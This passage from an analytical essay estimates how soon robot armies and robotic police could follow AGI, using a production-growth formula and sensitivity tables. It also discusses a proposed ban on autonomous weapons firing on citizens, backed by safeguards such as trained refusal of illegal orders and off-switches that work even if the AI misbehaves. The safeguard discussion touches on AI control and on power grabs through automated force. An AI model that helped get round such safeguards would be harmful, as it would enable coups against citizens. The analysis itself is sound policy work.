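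China has displayed similar machines. Its troops brought a robot dog carrying a rifle to an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included four-legged "robot wolves" and uncrewed ground vehicles. Parades and exercises are poor evidence of how many such machines a country has in service.

### What police robots do now

Police use robots mainly to observe from a safe distance. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, and the drones often arrive before the officers. The American Civil Liberties Union estimated in 2023 that about 1,400 US police departments used drones, less than a tenth of the country's law enforcement agencies. Only about 15 had permission to fly them beyond the operator's sight.

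Ground robots have met more public opposition. New York's police department ended its lease of a robot dog in 2021 after widespread criticism, then announced in 2023 that it would buy two. The criticism therefore delayed the department's use of an unarmed robot by about two years. The department also tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, but officers had to accompany it, and the trial ended after a few months.

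Rules on armed police robots vary from place to place. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The city's police had about a dozen working ground robots, none with guns. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but allowed less lethal ones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies only to the military.

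Chinese police have been more willing to put robots on the street. A patrol robot with an electric-shock device went into service at Shenzhen's airport in 2016. In late 2024, a ball-shaped robot rolled alongside officers in Wenzhou, and a few months later a humanoid joined a patrol in Shenzhen and waved at passers-by. Like the robot in Times Square, the two newer robots accompanied human officers instead of replacing them.

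Some of these cases are several years old, and police may well use more robots now. But none of the machines made arrests, and police use was far below Ukraine's 1,000 ground missions a day. This supports the case for separate timelines for armies and police, at least while the machines are no more capable than today's.

The gap between military and police automation would not necessarily last after AGI. Police have adopted ground robots fastest for the work most like war, such as bomb disposal and armed stand-offs. These jobs could be automated soon after their military equivalents, because the danger to officers is obvious and few bystanders are nearby. Patrol, arrests and crowd control would probably take longer.

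### A ban on domestic use

Forethought tentatively suggests a "hard line against AI weapons firing on domestic citizens", which would deliberately keep the dates for automating armies and police apart. A government could use fully autonomous weapons abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or AI systems. If its own people rebelled, it could use only human soldiers against them.

Forethought's rule is stricter than current American law on putting down rebellions. The Insurrection Act lets the president send soldiers against a rebellion and doesn't distinguish between humans and machines. Under Forethought's rule, the president could send only human soldiers, who could refuse.

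The rule would also prevent the army from ever being fully automated, because the government would need to keep enough human soldiers to put down a rebellion. If the robots stayed out of the conflict, these soldiers would only need to be stronger than the rebels, so they could be weaker than the robots.

The ban covers fully autonomous weapons, so police could still use unarmed patrol robots, surveillance drones and weapons that a person controls. It would block the last step, in which armed machines enforce the law without human officers. The table shows how far apart the dates for automating armies and police might be in different circumstances.

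| Circumstances | When robotic police could follow a robot army |
|---|---|
| No ban, and both forces buy robots at the same time | Within a year, if law and skills cause no delay |
| No ban, and police wait for the army's surplus | About six years, as with mine-resistant vehicles |
| The ban holds | Never, if the police would need autonomous weapons |
| The government lifts the ban after building the army | As soon as it can retrain and reassign the robots |

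The last row is the most worrying. Roughly 180,000 robots could cover the hours worked by America's police, and that is only about a seventh of a robot army of 1.3 million. A government that had obeyed the ban for years could therefore have enough robots for a police force almost as soon as it stopped obeying. Those robots could enforce a curfew even if they were poor at detective work.

The ban's protection therefore depends on how hard the ban is to remove. Forethought proposes training the rule into the AI so that the robots would refuse an illegal order to fire, dividing control of the robots among many officers, and fitting off-switches that work even if the AI misbehaves. A president would then have to get the AI retrained and win over the other officers, which is harder than signing an order. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might still remove some of these safeguards, and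 that a government might deploy robots without them in a crisis.

The wording of the rule would also need work. A ban on firing at citizens would protect Americans abroad, but a rule permitting use of the weapons in foreign countries might not. It is also unclear whether foreigners living peacefully in the country would have the same protection as citizens, or what the robots should do about citizens who join an invading army. Forethought expects dangerous edge cases and wants many independent groups to test for them before any army deploys the robots.

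The exception for invaders is probably the easiest to abuse. Governments often accuse protesters of working for a foreign power, and a ruler who could make the robots accept that accusation would have robotic police without repealing anything. A court or another independent body would have to decide who counted as an invader, quickly enough for the army to fight a real one.

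## How far the dates move when the assumptions change

Forecasts of when robot armies and robotic police could exist depend on a few numbers, such as how many robots factories make at the start and how quickly output doubles. A simple formula turns those numbers into a date. Changing one number at a time shows how many years each disagreement shifts the date.

### The calculator

Suppose factories start out making *R* robots a year and double their output every *d* years. After *t* years they make *R* × 2^(*t*/*d*) a year. Adding up everything they have made by then, and ignoring wear, gives the stock:

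*S* = (*R* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. Solving for the time gives:

*t* = *d* × log₂(1 + *S* × ln 2 / (*R* × *d*))

The log₂ of a number is how many times 1 has to double to reach it.

For example, if output starts at the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027 and doubles every year, making 1 million takes about 2.2 years. Multiplying 1 million by 0.693 (the natural log of 2) and dividing by 200,000 gives 3.47, and adding 1 gives 4.47. Getting from 1 to 4.47 takes 2.16 doublings, at one year each.

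| Robots needed | Starting output a year | Doubling every six months | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 million | 16,000 | 3.2 years | 5.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 8.4 years |

The doubling time makes no difference to a force of 10,000, about the smallest that Davidson thought could stage a coup, because factories making 200,000 robots a year would build that many in about 18 days. For a force of a million, lengthening the doubling time from six months to two years adds nearly six years if the scale-up starts from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, but only 1.4 years if annual output has already reached 200,000. If the industry grows as expected before AGI, the dates will therefore depend much less on the doubling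 time.

The formula covers only the growth part of the lag. The full sum is:

lag = wait for capable robots + wait for new factories + *t* + wait for fielding

### One change at a time

The table below starts from a single baseline. The armed forces want 1.3 million robots, about one for each member of the US active-duty military, and receive one in twenty of those made. Output starts at 200,000 a year, each robot replaces one person, and none wears out. The baseline is a fixed point for measuring changes, not a forecast. All the figures are years of growth and exclude the waits.

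| Assumption changed | Doubling every six months | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Output starts at 16,000 a year | 5.6 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Output starts at 1 million a year | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Force of 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Armed forces get half the robots | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Armed forces get one in a hundred | 4.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
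| Each robot covers three people's shifts | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Robots last three years on average | 3.9 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Robots last one month on average | 5.4 | 10.7 | 21.3 |

The size of the force has the largest effect on the dates. With yearly doubling, an army as large as America's takes nearly six years longer than a force of 10,000.

If any input other than the doubling time changes by some factor, the date moves by roughly the time output takes to grow by that factor. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 20 months if output doubles every six months and more than six and a half years if it doubles every two years. Errors in the other inputs therefore matter more when doubling is slow. A forecaster who correctly expects fast doubling can be badly wrong about them and still be only a year or two out.

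Losses lengthen the wait, because factories have to replace failed robots as well as enlarge the stock. If a fraction *w* of the stock fails each year, the formula becomes approximately *t* = *d* × log₂(1 + *S* × (ln 2 / *d* + *w*) / *R*), where *R* now counts only the robots that the armed forces receive. Todd assumed in one cost estimate that a robot working around the clock would last three years. With yearly doubling, that lifespan adds less than seven months to the wait. A lifespan of one month, which robots might have at the front in a war like Ukraine's, adds more than four years.

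The saving from longer shifts uses the assumption in *The Industrial Explosion* that a robot works three times as many hours as a person. That ratio is probably too high for infantry, because human soldiers don't stop work after eight hours, but it is reasonable for robots guarding a base.

The table changes one assumption at a time, but some assumptions affect others. With yearly doubling, giving the armed forces half the robots appears to save 3.2 years. But by Davidson and Hadshar's reasoning, it would also lengthen the doubling time from one year to two. The army would then be ready after 4.9 years instead of 3.3, halving the time saved.

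The gains from reinvestment also give a government a reason to delay building weapons. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, by Binder, compares two countries of equal size whose economies could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second and could then build weapons faster.

### If growth isn't steady

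The formula assumes a constant doubling time, although many forecasters expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings of output, the baseline falls from 6.5 years to 5.0. Three doublings is near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, the baseline falls only to 6.1 years.

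Real output also rises in jumps. The robot maker Figure reports going from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, or doubling its output every 26 days. At that pace, world output would grow from 200,000 a year to 12 million in about five months. But this was one company getting one new factory running, and such growth can soon level off, as AgiBot's did in 2026.

Jumps like these matter most for small forces. One new factory could bring forward the date of a 10,000-robot force by months. An army of 1.3 million robots would come from many factories opening at different times, so the jumps would partly even out.

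### When parts run short

The formula also allows output to keep doubling indefinitely, but the present supply of precision reducers would cap humanoid production at about 500,000 a year. At that rate, a million robots would take two years to make and 10 million would take twenty. In the next table, output starts at 200,000 a year and doubles yearly until it reaches the cap. The last row shows how many robots factories would have to make for the armed forces to get 1.3 million, if they received one in every twenty.

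| Robots made | No cap | Cap stays at 500,000 a year | Cap doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 million | 5.2 years | 20.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 26 million | 6.5 years | 52.5 years | 8.6 years |

Denain and Rivière forecast that reducer output will double about every two years even without a demand shock. At that rate, the cap on robot output would delay an army of 1.3 million by only about two years. If reducer output instead grew tenfold in the three years after a shock, the low end of what they consider plausible, the cap would rise faster than robot output and never limit it. A fixed cap, which nobody expects, would make a large robot army impossible for decades unless the armed forces took most of the robots.

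Once the supply of parts limits production, faster assembly hardly helps. If that limit doubles every two years, the army would be ready less than three weeks sooner with robot factories that could double their output every six months instead of every year. A government in that position would do better to pay for reducer plants than for robot plants.

Other limits might appear only after several doublings. If a shortage of computer chips held robot output at 3.2 million a year after four doublings, the baseline would rise from 6.5 years to 10.8. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought such a shortage might affect only the most advanced chips, which need extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The reader also thought factories could expand production of simpler chips much more easily. In that case, the delay would depend on how much advanced computing each robot needs.

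A task that only people can do would also limit growth, but probably less. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold (4.3 doublings) before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. This figure is for the whole economy, so a robot industry that could recruit from other industries could grow further.

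### Delays that faster factories can't shorten

Faster doubling shortens only one part of the lag. If robots become capable a year after AGI, new factories take nine months to open, and the armed forces need two years to field the robots, those waits alone add up to 3.75 years.

| Doubling time | Growth | Total lag | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 11.1 years | 14.8 years | 25% |
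| One year | 6.5 years | 10.3 years | 37% |
| Six months | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | 50% |
| Five weeks | 0.9 years | 4.7 years | 80% |

The five-week figure comes from a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, who argued that most industrial processes run faster in smaller machines and proposed building an economy at one-fifth scale. Even if that worked, the total lag would be more than four and a half years, and nearly all of that time would be spent waiting.

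Faster doubling helps even less when parts of the lag overlap. Suppose the armed forces use the Pentagon's five-year purchasing route, starting when the new factories open. The total lag is then 8.3 years if output doubles every year and 6.8 years if it doubles every six months. Doubling faster than that would not shorten the lag, because the robots would be finished before the purchasing process was complete.

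Some waits are much easier to shorten than others. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes that AGI removes all regulatory and administrative delay and that robot crews build around the clock. He also leaves out the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers, because most of that time is spent in a queue rather than in manufacturing. More factories would shorten the queue, but concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip plants need time to reduce their share of faulty chips.

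A government could shorten the fielding delay by accepting untested machines, as the US did with the B-29, but it couldn't shorten construction the same way.

### Why the short and long forecasts differ

The next table runs the forecasters' own numbers through the calculator, keeping the army at 1.3 million robots and the share at one in twenty. The doubling times for Todd and for Denain and Rivière are calculated from their starting and final output. The last row starts with Lee's estimate of a decade or more between AI that can direct human workers and robots that can affordably replace them, then uses an 18-month doubling time from the middle of Todd's standard path.

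| Assumptions | Wait before growth | Starting output a year | Doubling time | Years to the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 1.4 years | 12 million | 12 months | 2.7 |
| Todd, converted car plants | Not included | 10,000 | 3.6 months | 3.8 |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible range | Not included | 200,000 | 6–8 months | 3.9–4.6 |
| Todd, standard path | Not included | 10,000 | 14–22 months | 13–18 |
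| Lee's decade, then slow growth | 10 years | 200,000 | 18 months | 18.9 |

Todd's conversion estimate and Denain and Rivière's range give nearly the same date, although Todd expects annual robot production to eventually be about a hundred times higher. The dates are close because Todd's path starts from a much lower output, and the army would be complete long before production reached a billion robots a year.

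The slow combination in the last row gives a date about 16 years later than *AI 2027* does. Changing one number at a time to its *AI 2027* value shows roughly where the gap comes from. Cutting the wait from ten years to 17 months moves the date 8.6 years earlier. Starting at 12 million robots a year instead of 200,000 moves it 7.4 years earlier. Shortening the doubling time from 18 months to 12 moves it only 2.4 years earlier, or just two months if output already starts at 12 million.

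The disagreement is mostly about how soon after AGI robots can do the work, and whether companies could convert existing factories within months. The yearly doubling time, the main focus of the growth models, explains little of it. This result depends partly on counting Lee's full decade before adding all the later growth. That may count a few years twice, because his decade ends when robots are affordable, which would itself require some mass production.

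The short lag in *AI 2027* also depends on treating all robots as interchangeable. Its figure of 12 million robots a year includes machine tools and other equipment that couldn't fight. If only a quarter of the machines were suitable for an army, and the armed forces got one in twenty of those, the lag would rise from 2.7 to 4.2 years.

For a force of 10,000, the two forecasts are about nine years apart instead of 16, and nearly all of that gap comes from the wait for capable robots. For someone worried mainly about a coup, what robots can do therefore matters more than how many factories there are.

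### Published models

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* contains the closest published test of this kind. Binder found that the time an economy takes to double depends strongly on how fast its automated part can grow, but only weakly on the share of GDP that investors divert to it each year. Cutting that share from 13% to 0.1% delays the doubling by about seven years. This 130-fold cut equals about seven doublings, so the calculator would give the same delay with a doubling time of one year.

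Construction delays add more time in Binder's fuller model than in the calculator. The table shows how many years electricity and other utilities take to double their output, assuming equipment runs around the clock except for necessary stops.

| Share of output saved | No construction delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

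A one-year delay adds about three years, because new power stations need machinery from new factories, which also take time to build. The calculator adds the factory delay only once, which is reasonable if the doubling time comes from past production surges, because those already include the time companies spent building later factories. Someone who uses a doubling time from a model without delays should add more time.

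*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* adds obstacles one after another and recalculates the economy's growth rate each time. The last column of this table shows the calculator's result for the baseline army at each of the resulting doubling times.

| Obstacles included | Doubling time | Years to the army |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 5.9 |
| Also poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels | 12 months | 6.5 |
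| Also delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 14 months | 7.4 |
| Also ordinary consumption | 26 months | 11.7 |

Consumption adds more time than all the other additions combined. It is also the hardest of these numbers to predict, and Binder expects an arms race to push it down. If machines ran nonstop, the army would take 7.6 years even with every obstacle included. All these totals are probably too long, since robot numbers would grow faster than the rest of the economy at first, but the differences between the rows are still useful.

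Some economists expect much slower change. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which automation gradually spreads through the production of goods and ideas, and fitted it to American history. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but "remarkably" slowly. The model is a better guide to a future in which automation continues much as it has in the past than to one with AGI, when AI could take over nearly all cognitive work at once.

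Two interactive models let users change the assumptions, but neither is designed to estimate the size of a robot army. *GATE* (2025), hosted by Epoch AI, simulates investment, automation and economic growth. It includes the extra cost of expanding factories and computing quickly, which the calculator omits.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the years before the robots. It estimates how quickly AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, but leaves out hardware production and the automation of the wider economy. The model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder. Lifland raised his own estimate to 60%, partly because he thought those omissions could matter within a year or so. Here too the inputs affect each other, since faster factories could also shorten the wait for better AI.

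Lifland still gave a 40% chance that the step would take more than three years, while *AI 2027* has it taking nine months. If it took three years and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the army would arrive two and a quarter years later. If the robot economy took two years to double instead of one, the army would be delayed by less than four months.
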